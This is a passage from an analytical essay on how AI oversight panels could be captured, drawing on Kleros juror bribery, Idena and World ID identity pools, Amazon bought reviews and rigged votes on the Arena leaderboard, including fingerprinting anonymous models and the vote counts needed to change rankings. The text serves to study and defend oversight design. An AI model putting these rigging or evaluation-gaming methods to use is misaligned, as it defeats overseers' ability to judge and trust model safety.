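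A later governance proposal on Goverland states that the Kleros cooperative does not stake PNK in the court, but this does not cover tokens its founders hold personally. Kleros supporters have also pointed to Eisenberg's prosecution over trading on another platform, Mango Markets, which has no bearing on who held the votes. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a judge overturned the jury's verdict against him, citing the wrong venue and insufficient evidence.

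It is established that Kleros jurors ruled on the claims and that Kleros supporters worried about how little PNK was staked. It remains an allegation that Lesaege controlled a majority, or used one to protect his own money. The innocent explanation, that supporters rushed to stake tokens to make the court safer, is also a problem for Kleros, because it would mean that verdicts depended more on which side could bring in more stake than on jurors' views of the evidence.

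Appeals should have helped, because they eventually move a case to a court with more stake. But a case can go through several rounds in a subcourt first, and Sharma concedes that collusion is more likely where the pool of jurors is small. Under Kleros' policy, jurors in a higher court should also uphold the earlier ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no evidence of an attack. An AI oversight body with small specialist panels, such as for biological weapons or cybersecurity, would face the same trade-off. The specialists know more, but an attacker would have fewer people to bribe, and a general panel would be reluctant to overrule them.

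### What hidden votes protect

In the Doges pilot, anyone could see each vote on the blockchain as soon as a juror cast it, so late voters could have copied early ones. Kleros looked for signs of this in 26 split rounds outside the p+epsilon attacks. Jurors cast 11 losing votes after the other side already had a majority, compared with about 13 expected if the votes came in random order. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the test found no good evidence of copying.

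Kleros can prevent copying with a method called commit-and-reveal. Each juror publishes a short code calculated from her vote, a secret random number and her account address. Nobody can work out the vote from the code. After voting closes, she publishes the vote and the random number, and the software checks that they produce the same code. Another juror can't reuse her code because it depends on her address.

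This hides her vote, but she can still prove it to a briber by telling him the vote and the random number, so he can repeat the calculation. After the reveal, everyone's vote is public, as on Snapshot.

Kleros has considered penalizing jurors who give away their votes early. But its developers admitted in the forum post *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* that a juror can get around a penalty for revealing the random number by setting up a contract that destroys her own deposit unless she votes a certain way. Anyone who sees the contract can predict her vote. Lesaege and colleagues suggested having a separate Kleros court rule on such behavior. Schuh's list of future work includes a bounty for people who report leaked votes, which would at least make it risky for a juror to hand her receipt to a stranger.

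Sharma mentions Telegram groups where jurors debate cases they have been drawn for, and presents this as an advantage because jurors can persuade each other, as they do in an ordinary jury room. The groups also give colluders a place to meet. Some courts may not hide votes at all. One proposal on Goverland would create a court for prediction markets and similar questions without hidden votes, so that it could rule faster.

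### The price of a bought majority

Schuh gives a formula for what an ordinary bribe would cost if the victim appealed every bad ruling. The briber has to buy a majority of each jury and compensate each bought juror for a lost fee *f* and a penalty *λ*. With *J* jurors in the first round and *m* appeals, the total is at least

$$C = \frac{(J+1)(2^{m+1}-1)}{2}\,(f+\lambda)$$

His example is a dispute over a $2,000 freelance payment, with three jurors and a fee of $5 each. If the tokens that jurors stake are worth a dollar apiece, the penalty is $200, so each vote costs at least $205:

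| Appeals | Votes to buy in all | Least total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $410 |
| 1 | 6 | $1,230 |
| 2 | 14 | $2,870 |
| 3 | 30 | $6,150 |

Bribing the first jury would be profitable if the victim didn't appeal or appealed only once. A second appeal would push the cost of bribery above the $2,000 at stake. Under Schuh's rules, the two appeals would cost the victim only $230 upfront, including a refundable $110 bond.

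The formula assumes that the briber pays whether or not the attack works. With a p+epsilon offer, the briber would have to show a large budget but would keep it if the attack worked. Schuh argues that appeals enlarge that budget and that a captured court's token would collapse in value while the attacker still held it. But Accord lets a court use any token as its stake, including a dollar stablecoin, which wouldn't lose its value just because one court was corrupt. Accord's evidence so far comes from calculations and a simulation of the jury draw, and neither tests how real jurors respond to bribes.

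A briber can also pay the victim not to appeal, as Schuh acknowledges. In a dispute over a freelance payment, the bribe would have to be close to what the victim expects to win. If an AI panel wrongly approves a dangerous model, the developer won't appeal, and the people the model may harm are scattered and may not know about the ruling. The briber then only has to bribe the first jury, unless someone else has the duty and the money to appeal.

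## Idena and proof that each voter is a different person

Kleros can't check whether two accounts belong to the same person, so it lets one person hold several seats on a jury. A body that gives each person one vote has to make that check.

Quadratic voting shows how much can depend on each voter being a different person. Each member gets the same budget of credits to spend across many questions, and casting *n* votes on one question costs *n*² credits. Members can put more votes behind the questions they care about most, but each extra vote costs more than the last. One person would pay 10,000 credits for 100 votes on a question, while someone with 100 identities could cast one vote from each for a total of 100 credits. In general, spreading *n* votes evenly over *m* identities cuts the cost from *n*² to *n*²/*m*.

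Each false identity also gets its own budget. If each member gets 100 credits, an honest member can cast 10 votes on a question, while the owner of 100 identities can cast 1,000. Real people can get the same discount by trading favors. If 100 members each cast one vote for a friend's cause, the cause gets 100 votes for a total of 100 credits.

Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), Vincent Conitzer studied how much a result can depend on votes if extra identities are free. He considered rules that treat all options alike and never reward anyone for staying away or for voting more than once. Suppose a panel is deciding whether to release a model, and at least one person has voted for release. A second vote for release can't raise the chance of release, because then the first voter would gain by casting it under a false name. It can't lower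 the chance either, because then the second voter would do better not to vote. So the result can depend only on whether each side has any votes, not on how many it has. If 1,000 people vote for release and one votes against, the panel has to toss a coin. With more than two options, the most responsive rule picks two at random and decides between them in the same way.

Conitzer's result doesn't apply if extra identities are costly. Token-weighted voting makes them useless by counting tokens instead of people. The alternative is proof of personhood, a test meant to show that each account belongs to a different living person.

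### Idena's puzzle sessions

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, was designed to give each person one account, one vote and one reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers its history up to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and Nikulin and Berman hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

Every one to three weeks, all participants went online at the same moment and solved six picture puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle was a set of photos, arranged by another participant, that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. The puzzles kept out bots, and testing everyone simultaneously, one of Douceur's conditions, kept one person from taking the test repeatedly under different names. By anecdotal estimates, a few unusually quick people managed two accounts, and very rarely three.

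Bots failed to create fake accounts during the period studied, but the puzzles would probably be a weaker barrier now. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge in reCAPTCHAv2, a common website test for bots, in no more attempts than a person needs.

Accounts earned tokens for passing a session and for running a node, a computer that helps maintain the blockchain. From one session to the next, an account earned between $1.60 and $98, with a median of $14, for about 15 minutes of a person's time.

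To stop people from selling accounts, Idena locked 20% of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw the locked tokens, but the account then lost its status as a unique person. A buyer therefore risked the seller withdrawing the tokens and leaving the account worthless. MACI uses a deposit in much the same way. Idena buyers also had to find someone to solve the puzzles at every session. These measures discouraged account sales, so people who wanted many accounts hired humans instead.

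### How pools took over the accounts

Idena had more than 6,000 accounts after 18 months, and its public records showed groups of them sending their rewards to one address at the same time. Modified versions of its software let people solve puzzles without seeing their account's private key. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about running a "human pool", and had found more than 500 people who would attend sessions, or recruit others to attend, for payment in local currency.

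Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering, and it was very profitable. At median local wages, 15 minutes of work cost about 55 cents in Russia and 18 cents in Indonesia, where another large pool operated. An operator who paid these wages and collected the median reward kept more than $13 per account, before other costs.

Idena added watermarks to its puzzles to alert participants, but few of them left their pools. Expelling known pools wouldn't have worked either, because they could have returned under new names. In March 2021 Idena let accounts openly join a pool that ran one node for all of them, in exchange for the whole pool having only one vote.

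The bargain made pools visible and also made them cheaper to run. For a pool of *a* accounts, let *c* be the reward for a session, *m* the reward for running a node, *t* the cost of a person's time and *n* the cost of a node. The pool's profit changed from

$$a(c + m - t - n) \quad \text{to} \quad a(c + m - t) - n$$

An operator with 500 accounts no longer had to pay for 499 of the nodes. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of all accounts to 61%, while people running their own accounts fell from 62% to 27%. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. On May 7, accounts, rewards and votes were divided roughly like this:

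| | Accounts | Rewards | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pools (more than 15 accounts) | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |
| Small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Single accounts | 27% | 18% | 89% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In every pool, the accounts acted simultaneously or in sequence and funneled money to the operator, which suggests that the operator held their private keys. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, which left 23 separate operations. Together they controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. The three largest had 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

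The evidence that operators held the keys is strong. It is harder to show that the people behind the accounts didn't understand what they had given up, because a voluntary pool could leave the same records. The study's evidence that they didn't understand is circumstantial. Nobody advertised a key-holding service, and hardly any participants complained of broken promises. Operators with about 14% of the accounts admitted to paying people to attend, and one Egyptian operator posted pictures of children taking part. Whether participants understood the deal matters little to the risk of someone capturing a vote, since the operator could use their accounts either way.

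The pool operators gained control of accounts and rewards but not of the vote. If every account had kept its vote, the 23 operators would have needed only a sixth of the remaining votes for a majority. They could have regained their votes by splitting up their pools and waiting three sessions, but none did, apparently because they valued a shared node more. An attacker trying to capture an AI panel would want the votes, so they would have no reason to declare a pool that reduced 500 votes to one.

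By May 2022 the remaining independent members feared that Idena would collapse. Pool operators were selling their tokens as soon as they earned them, which pushed down the price, and the number of independent nodes had fallen to about a tenth of the number of accounts. The independent members still had most of the votes, and they changed the rules so that rewards depended partly on how many tokens an account had locked up, though rewards grew more slowly than the stake. The change ended the attempt to reward each person equally. It also made hiring people less attractive, and two of the three largest operations later shut down.

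Idena's test ensured that nearly every account had its own living person behind it, but it couldn't show whether that person decided how the account voted. Hiring 501 people, a majority of a panel of 1,001, would cost about $7,000 a session at Idena's median reward. The proofs of key control that Kelkar and colleagues designed wouldn't have shown who decided the votes either. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that such a proof shows that somebody has free use of a key, but that person may be the pool operator.

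### Eye scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, runs the largest proof-of-personhood system. Its Orb device photographs a person's face and irises and checks that the person hasn't registered before. Porcelli cites World's own count of about 18 million verified people. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the app is now available in most of the world, but that users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human.

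World ID also has weaker levels of verification. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) explains that users can verify themselves with a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan, and that each service decides which to accept. An AI panel that accepted selfies would get much less protection against fake identities than one that required Orb scans.

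People have been selling verified accounts for years. In 2023 World acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in which people had signed up for an ID that went to someone else's phone, according to The Block. CoinGape's *Worldcoin Faces Singapore Probe Over Illicit Account Sales* reports that Singapore later investigated people suspected of trading accounts. In April 2026 the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT alleged that there was a black market in verified accounts (Basu, 2026, *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*). CoinGape describes a screenshot of accounts on offer for as little as $0.50. At that price 501 accounts would cost about $250, though the screenshot doesn't show that the accounts worked or that anyone could buy hundreds of them.

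World mainly counters account sales with Face Auth, which compares a new selfie with the picture the Orb took. The Defiant's *worldcoin pilots face auth account verification to prevent fraud* describes it as a defense against people who steal or buy someone's phone. It should make outright sales much harder, but it is less effective against an operator like those on Idena, who can pay the real owner to take the selfie. The protection also depends on how often a service requires a new selfie. In October 2026 World opened its check for Zoom calls to all of Zoom's business customers. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that one check lasts 24 hours by default, but that employers can extend this to 30 days.

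Users and services have to trust the Orb, the company behind it and whatever carries out the later face checks. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft World design, separate from Face Auth, in which closed software on a protected cloud computer sees the raw face images and signs the result. World's co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI, which is a further problem for AI oversight because whoever issues identities could invent people. Nothing suggests that World has done this, but a panel judging OpenAI's models would have good reason to choose another issuer.

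People can't enroll if they can't reach an Orb or don't want to give a company a picture of their eyes. According to Torpey, Hong Kong and the Philippines have ordered World to stop scanning, and a Kenyan court ruled that it must delete the data it had collected there. The court found that World had used tokens to induce people to consent. Paying people to enroll therefore creates a legal problem as well as a market for their accounts.

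### Government documents

A body that accepts government documents can use checks that states have already made. The European Union requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Porcelli proposes using the wallets to prove personhood without revealing names. One issuer would check the wallet and give its holder a limited number of anonymous tokens. Websites would accept a token without learning whose it was.

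The limit doesn't yet apply per person. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and current wallets let users delete a pseudonym and make another. A person can also have more than one wallet. Even someone with only one set of tokens can rent them out. Porcelli accepts that the design puts a price on renting but doesn't prevent it.

Faking a document costs more than buying the cheapest World accounts on offer. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Web fraud enters a new age*, reports that criminals sell complete synthetic identities from $200 each, and that these are said to pass financial firms' checks. At that price, 501 identities would cost about $100,000. A document with a chip containing signed data should be harder to fake than one a user photographs and uploads.

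Hiring a real person is probably cheaper. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around login checks, for a median of $25. Hiring 501 people at that rate would cost about $12,500. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), an audit centered on the hiring site RentAHuman, notes that a job listing may ask workers to use a personal account. This shows that there are already ways to hire people for this kind of work, though it isn't evidence of vote buying.

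Government documents also require trust in the state, which could print false ones or withhold real ones, as Buterin warned. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 850 million people have no official identification. A European panel could perhaps rely on European wallets, but a global panel that relied on them would exclude most of the world.

### Vouching by acquaintances

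A network can instead start with some trusted members and let them vouch for people they know. This needs no eye scanner or passport, but it leaves out people with few connections. Adler and colleagues point out that vouching is better evidence that someone exists than that they have only one account, because a person can ask colleagues for one credential and neighbors for another.

Proof of Humanity requires an applicant to submit a video and a refundable deposit, and at least one existing member must vouch for them, according to Ohlhaver and colleagues. Other members then have several days to challenge the application, and Kleros jurors decide any dispute. Someone who gained control of the jury could therefore get fake identities admitted.

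Nobody has published a reliable price for a false identity obtained this way. Once an attacker has enough accounts to vouch for newcomers, another false identity may cost little more than a deposit and a convincing video, which AI has made much cheaper to produce. A careful group of friends might notice a false member, but in a network large enough to supply a global panel, most members would be strangers to each other.

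### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a credential that could rest on any of these checks. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one. The holder can prove to a website that they are a person without revealing who they are, and they have a different pseudonym on each site. Even if the issuer and the websites worked together, they couldn't use the credential to connect a person's accounts. The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography, which the researchers thought was the case.

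Each person is limited to one credential per issuer, so a panel that accepts credentials from three issuers could give one person three votes. An issuer could also create false credentials, so the researchers suggest outside audits. To limit theft and resale, credentials would expire or holders would have to prove again that they were the rightful owners. Neither measure stops a holder from passing a check and then letting someone else, or an AI agent, use the account.

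The check used to issue a personhood credential determines how much a false one costs and who is excluded. For instance, a credential based on passports excludes people without passports. Porcelli describes personhood credentials as a concept that has not been deployed, so there is no record of attacks to examine.

Their privacy would make puppeteering harder to detect. Researchers discovered Idena's pools because they could see hundreds of accounts sending money to the same place. If nobody can connect a person's accounts, websites can't work together to identify accounts that seem to have the same operator. An AI panel would still need the privacy, since members might otherwise fear retaliation from a developer or a government.

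All of these systems control who gets an account, but not what happens to it afterwards. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the guarantees of World ID and anonymous tokens hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credentials and software can't generate them.

### Giving less weight to connected voters

Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that a voting system should consider how people are connected as well as how many there are. Two people who get their information from the same place, or take orders from the same operator, add less independent judgment than two strangers. The researchers suggest giving more weight to a proposal when its supporters usually disagree with each other, an approach known as bridging, and less when they all belong to one tight group.

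If a group of *n* closely connected voters counts as √*n* votes, a pool of 400 hired people has the weight of 20 independent voters. Idena's harsher rule, which gave a pool of any size one vote, saved the network from its pool operators. The square-root discount would also remove much of the advantage of trading favors under quadratic voting, because 100 friends would count as 10 supporters instead of 100.

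But honest communities also vote alike. If 400 nurses oppose a medical AI because they have all seen it make the same dangerous mistake, the formula reduces them to 20 votes as well, even though their agreement might be the best evidence the panel has. Idena's small pools, which the study calls family pools, lost votes in a similar way. The 411 pools held roughly 1,800 accounts but had only 411 votes. Their members had chosen to pool their accounts, whereas the nurses would have no say in how a formula classified them.

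The formula also needs information about who is connected to whom. Idena got it by offering operators lower running costs, but an attacker who only wants votes won't volunteer it. Looking for people who always vote the same way has the same weaknesses as measuring voting blocs, and secret ballots would make such people harder to find. Organizers could collect data on members' friendships, employers and payments, but Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that trying to separate good coordination from bad could lead to total surveillance. They want disclosure to be voluntary. Then the 400 nurses who openly belong to a union would count as 20, while 400 hired strangers who disclosed nothing would still count as 400.

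## Bought product reviews on Amazon

Amazon sellers routinely pay strangers for five-star reviews, and researchers have observed them doing so. These sellers cheat because it is profitable, whereas Kleros had to offer prizes to attract attackers to Doges on Trial. Judging a humidifier is much easier than judging an AI model, and a shopper probably has fewer qualms about taking a bribe than someone deciding whether a model is safe. But in both Amazon ratings and public rankings of AI models, volunteers do the judging and the party they judge makes money from a good score.

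### Refunds for reviews

Sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit buys the product on Amazon with her own money and posts a five-star review. The seller then refunds her through PayPal, and she keeps the product. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) found that sellers of about 15% of the products also paid a cash commission, which averaged $6.24.

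Account checks don't stop this trade, because the reviewer is a real customer using her own account. Amazon also labels her review a "Verified Purchase", because she did buy the product. As in Idena's pools, a real person is behind each account, but somebody else decides what that person says.

From March to October 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day. Each had about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day, though some people belonged to several groups. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but they soon reappeared. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) reports that the trade still operates openly, often through Facebook.

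A bought review costs the seller less than the refund, because the seller also receives the money from the sale. If the product costs *m* to make and sells for *P*, and the seller pays a commission *k*, then

$$\text{cost of one review} = m + 0.175P + k$$

The 17.5% covers sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's cut, which is 8% in some categories and 15% in most others. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, a review without a commission costs the seller about $19. Each extra sale to a genuine customer earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost of the review after 2.4 sales. If a better version costs $20 to make and sells at the same price, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales to break even. At a given price, fake reviews are therefore a better investment for the lower-quality product.

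Buying a few reviews can be enough to raise a product's rating. A product with 45 reviews averaging 4.3 stars needs 18 more five-star reviews to reach 4.5, which would cost the seller of the $15 version about $350.

Reviewers in these groups mostly work for a free product, typically priced at $24. If panelists accepted the same amount in cash, bribing 501 members of a 1,001-person panel would cost about $12,000. Recruiting them would be harder, though, because sellers need only a few willing people among millions of customers, while someone bribing a panel drawn by lottery has to win over about half of the particular people selected. An oversight body that anyone can join lacks this protection, because an attacker can recruit willing people first and then have them sign up.

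### What happened to ratings and sales

Research assistants picked posts from the groups roughly at random and identified the products. This gave about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. The median product had been on sale for five months and already had a rating of 4.5 stars, so the sellers were not mainly trying to launch new products or rescue bad ratings. The researchers compared these products with 2,714 competing ones.

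*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, reports that the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars after sellers began recruiting fake reviewers. The number of new reviews a week nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The improvement in ratings started to fade after two weeks. Once sellers stopped recruiting, the average fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks, and sales declined.

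Many sellers also cut prices or advertised more while they were buying reviews, which could explain the rise in sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around that time and got little or no benefit from it. Their products dropped about 22% in Amazon's sales ranking, while products whose sellers had recruited at other times rose about 16%. The deletion coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns in the US, which changed what people bought. The researchers adjusted for shifts that affected all products in a given week, but not for any that affected those 74 products differently.

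After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose, most of all for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began. Two months after recruiting ended, more than a fifth of new ratings for those products were one star. This is evidence against the argument, made by some economists, that fake reviews could work like advertising and help good new products get noticed, because ratings for good products should have held up. Some customers may have given one star because a product fell short of its inflated rating rather than because it was bad, but they had still been misled.

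### Late deletions

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers. Nobody outside Amazon knows what share of the fake reviews it deleted, or how many others it blocked before they appeared. The deleted reviews had higher ratings, more photos and longer text than the rest. Proof of purchase barely distinguished the two groups, since 98% of the deleted reviews came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of the others.

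The deletions also came late, and deleting a review doesn't undo the sales it has already produced. Half of the deleted reviews stayed up for at least 53 days, and the average was over 100 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. Products kept most of their improved position in search results for at least two months after recruiting stopped.

If an AI panel's approvals took effect two weeks after each vote, and investigators were as slow as Amazon, most of the corrupt approvals they discovered would already have taken effect. How much that matters depends on whether the decision can be reversed. The organizers of a public ranking can remove bad votes and recalculate the results. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

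### Finding sellers through shared reviewers

Products with bought reviews tend to have reviewers in common, because their sellers hire from the same small pool. If two products each have 100 reviewers picked at random from the 6.1 million people who had reviewed Amazon's home and kitchen products, the chance that they share at least one reviewer is about 1 in 600. If both sellers instead hire their 100 reviewers at random from one Facebook group of 16,000 members, the chance is almost 1 in 2.

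He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, turned this into a test. They linked any two products that shared a reviewer, then measured each product's place in the resulting network. The most useful measure was how often the products linked to a given product were also linked to each other. They trained software on 80% of the products, including the competitors, and tested it on the rest:

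| Information used | Accuracy | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 82% | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 81% | 75% | 14% |
| Review text | 77% | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 60% | 34% | 21% |
| All of these | 86% | 83% | 12% |

Shared reviewers were barely more informative than ratings and timing. Their main advantage is that they are harder to disguise, because a seller can easily change the wording or timing of reviews but can't easily find more people willing to write them.

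False alarms are a serious problem when few products have bought reviews. If 50 of 1,000 products had them, the best version in the table would correctly flag about 42 and wrongly flag about 113 others. It may wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary products than of the close competitors used in the test. When the researchers ran it on about 65,000 home and kitchen products, it flagged only about 1,500, according to UCLA Anderson Review. A false-alarm rate of 12% would have produced well over 7,000 flags.

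Amazon could also look for suspicious groups of products without knowing in advance which sellers had cheated. When the researchers sorted the home and kitchen products into 20 clusters, two clusters with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of those the software had flagged. This overlap is limited confirmation, because the clusters and the software both relied on shared reviewers, and nobody had checked which of these products had bought reviews.

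People outside Amazon can do similar work using only public data. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) describes a method that does this and identified 92.2% of a set of known recruited reviewers. When applied to Amazon reviews collected in 2023, the method placed about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases in groups that looked like recruiting campaigns. Outside checks are useful because Amazon earns a commission on the sales that fake reviews generate, even though the reviews damage its reputation.

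Even with good detection, Amazon has to decide what to do about products it suspects. He et al. warn that if Amazon banned sellers for having fake reviews, a seller could get a competitor banned by buying fake reviews for the competitor's product. They suggest moving suspected products down the search results instead, which would remove the profit from cheating and do less damage when the suspicion is wrong. Similarly, if an oversight panel threw out its approval of a developer whenever it found a bribed member, the developer's rivals would have a reason to bribe one.

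The method depends on reviewers who work for several sellers and leave a public record. A standing body whose members judge many AI models could produce such a record, but a panel that meets only once would leave no pattern to detect. Arena can search its own logs for abnormal voters.

### Reviews written by AI

Readers can no longer reliably identify a fake review from its text. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people distinguished real reviews from AI-written ones with 50.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The language models tested did no better. People were more suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to be fooled by fake negative ones.

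*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) offers some of the first causal evidence that people post AI-written reviews. The measured effects were modest, but they reflect only reviews that got past the platform's filters, and the study couldn't estimate how common such reviews are. The study suggests that companies may use them mainly to attack competitors. In the Facebook groups, by contrast, He and colleagues saw Amazon sellers buying only positive reviews. A seller who wanted a verified negative review would have had to pay full price for a competitor's product, whereas AI makes attacking a competitor almost free on a site that accepts reviews without proof of purchase.

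Proof of purchase still helps, even though sellers can refund the reviewers they hire. AI can write the review, but the seller still needs a customer account and a purchase, and hired reviewers can still be linked by the products they review in common. Similarly, if an AI oversight panel asked its members for written reasons, those reasons might help others check the verdict. But a well-written explanation would be poor evidence that the member had thought about the case, since AI could have written it.

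### The threat of punishment

Fake reviews are illegal and the authorities can fine an Amazon seller's business, a risk that anonymous token holders mostly don't face. In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule against fake reviews. According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews Testimonials* (2024), the rule bans buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The rule therefore covers the refund trade. The FTC can seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly break it. A Supreme Court decision had limited the FTC's older powers, which made it harder to obtain money in such cases.

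The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation (KJK, *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement*, 2026). If a bought review brought the seller of the $25 product ten extra sales, the seller would gain about $60. A 1 in 900 chance of paying the maximum penalty would cancel out that gain.

By December 2025, more than a year after the rule took effect, the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies that month. KJK reports that some concerned paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

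In April 2026, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of posting several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees and offering free products in exchange for other reviews. The company agreed to a $4 million judgment, but it and its two owners had to pay only $750,000 because they couldn't afford the rest. In May, the Justice Department sued Premium Home Service and asked for civil penalties under the rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*.

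In November, the clothing retailer Shein agreed to a much larger settlement of $100 million. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that the allegations also covered shipping times and the origin of Shein's cotton, so the sum doesn't measure what fake reviews cost. Shein did not admit liability.

The FTC has also become more lenient toward companies that supply tools for writing reviews. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating reviews. It later set that order aside, partly because it considered it an undue burden on AI innovation, according to LexBlog.

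US law also has limited reach over sellers abroad. He and colleagues found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they followed, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. A large AI developer with offices and assets in the US would be much easier to punish. But the FTC's rule was written for consumer reviews and testimonials, and it isn't clear that it would cover payments to members of an AI oversight panel. A panel could rely less on the rule by requiring developers, before it judged their models, to sign a contract that set a large fixed penalty for paying its members.

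## Rigging votes on the Arena ranking of AI models

Arena is a public ranking of AI models by user votes. Anyone can try the models for free, so Arena has no equivalent to Amazon's ability to check that a reviewer bought the product. Of all the systems covered so far, Arena is the closest to real AI oversight, but its votes mostly record which answer people liked, which doesn't necessarily make the model safe.

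A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously. The visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. Arena then reveals the models' names and records the vote. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a favorite company, so most attacks start by working out which model wrote which answer.

### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a score *R*. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

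$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the time, and one that leads by 10 points should win 51.4% of the time. Software looks for the scores that would make the recorded votes most likely. Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*). Only differences between scores matter, so Arena gave one older model a fixed score of 1,114 and placed the others relative to it.

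Because the software fits all the scores together, a vote on one pair of models also changes other models' scores. If model A has often beaten model C, a new vote for C over model B raises C's score and lowers B's. A's score also rises, because its past wins were against a model that is now rated higher, so A gains on B even though the vote didn't include A.

### Why someone would cheat

Companies use their places in the ranking to market their models (The Decoder, *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*). Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) write in *Leaderboard Hacking* that such rankings also influence which model customers choose and which developers get funding.

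Arena sells an evaluation service to customers that include AI developers whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena has also added a preliminary ranking of alignment, which covers whether models take actions nobody asked for or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anyone able to rig that ranking could make a model look safer than it is.

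People also bet on which company leads the ranking. One bet listed on Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, depended on which company had the highest Arena score at noon on September 30, 2025. In 2026, Struct showed $1.88 million in trades on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June. A bettor could rig a market like this by changing the ranking for a few minutes, without influencing the UMA holders who settle Polymarket's disputes.

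In 2025 a Reddit user claimed to have rigged Arena votes to win bets on two such markets. Commenters put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. The platform denied that the method could work, saying that a simple script wouldn't get past its protections and that an attacker might not notice the site filtering out their votes. Commenters pointed out that the platform never said it had found and blocked these votes, and complained that the post had disappeared at its request. The claim remains unproven. Even if the user did win the bets, the company they bet on might have come first without the rigged votes.

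### Recognizing an unnamed model

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how well hiding model names protects against rigged votes. They collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained simple software to recognize a target model from the words it used. With well-chosen prompts, the software was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Asking a model for its name often works too, but Arena discards votes on answers that contain a model's name.

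The researchers then simulated an attack on a copy of Arena's records, which held about 1.67 million votes on 129 models. The attacker keeps submitting prompts, votes for the target whenever it seems to appear, and skips the other pairs. An interaction is any prompt submitted, whether or not a vote follows:

| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
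| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many interactions because a given model appears in only about one in 65 pairs. Someone betting on which company will rank first would usually only need to swap the top two models, which took fewer than 700 votes.

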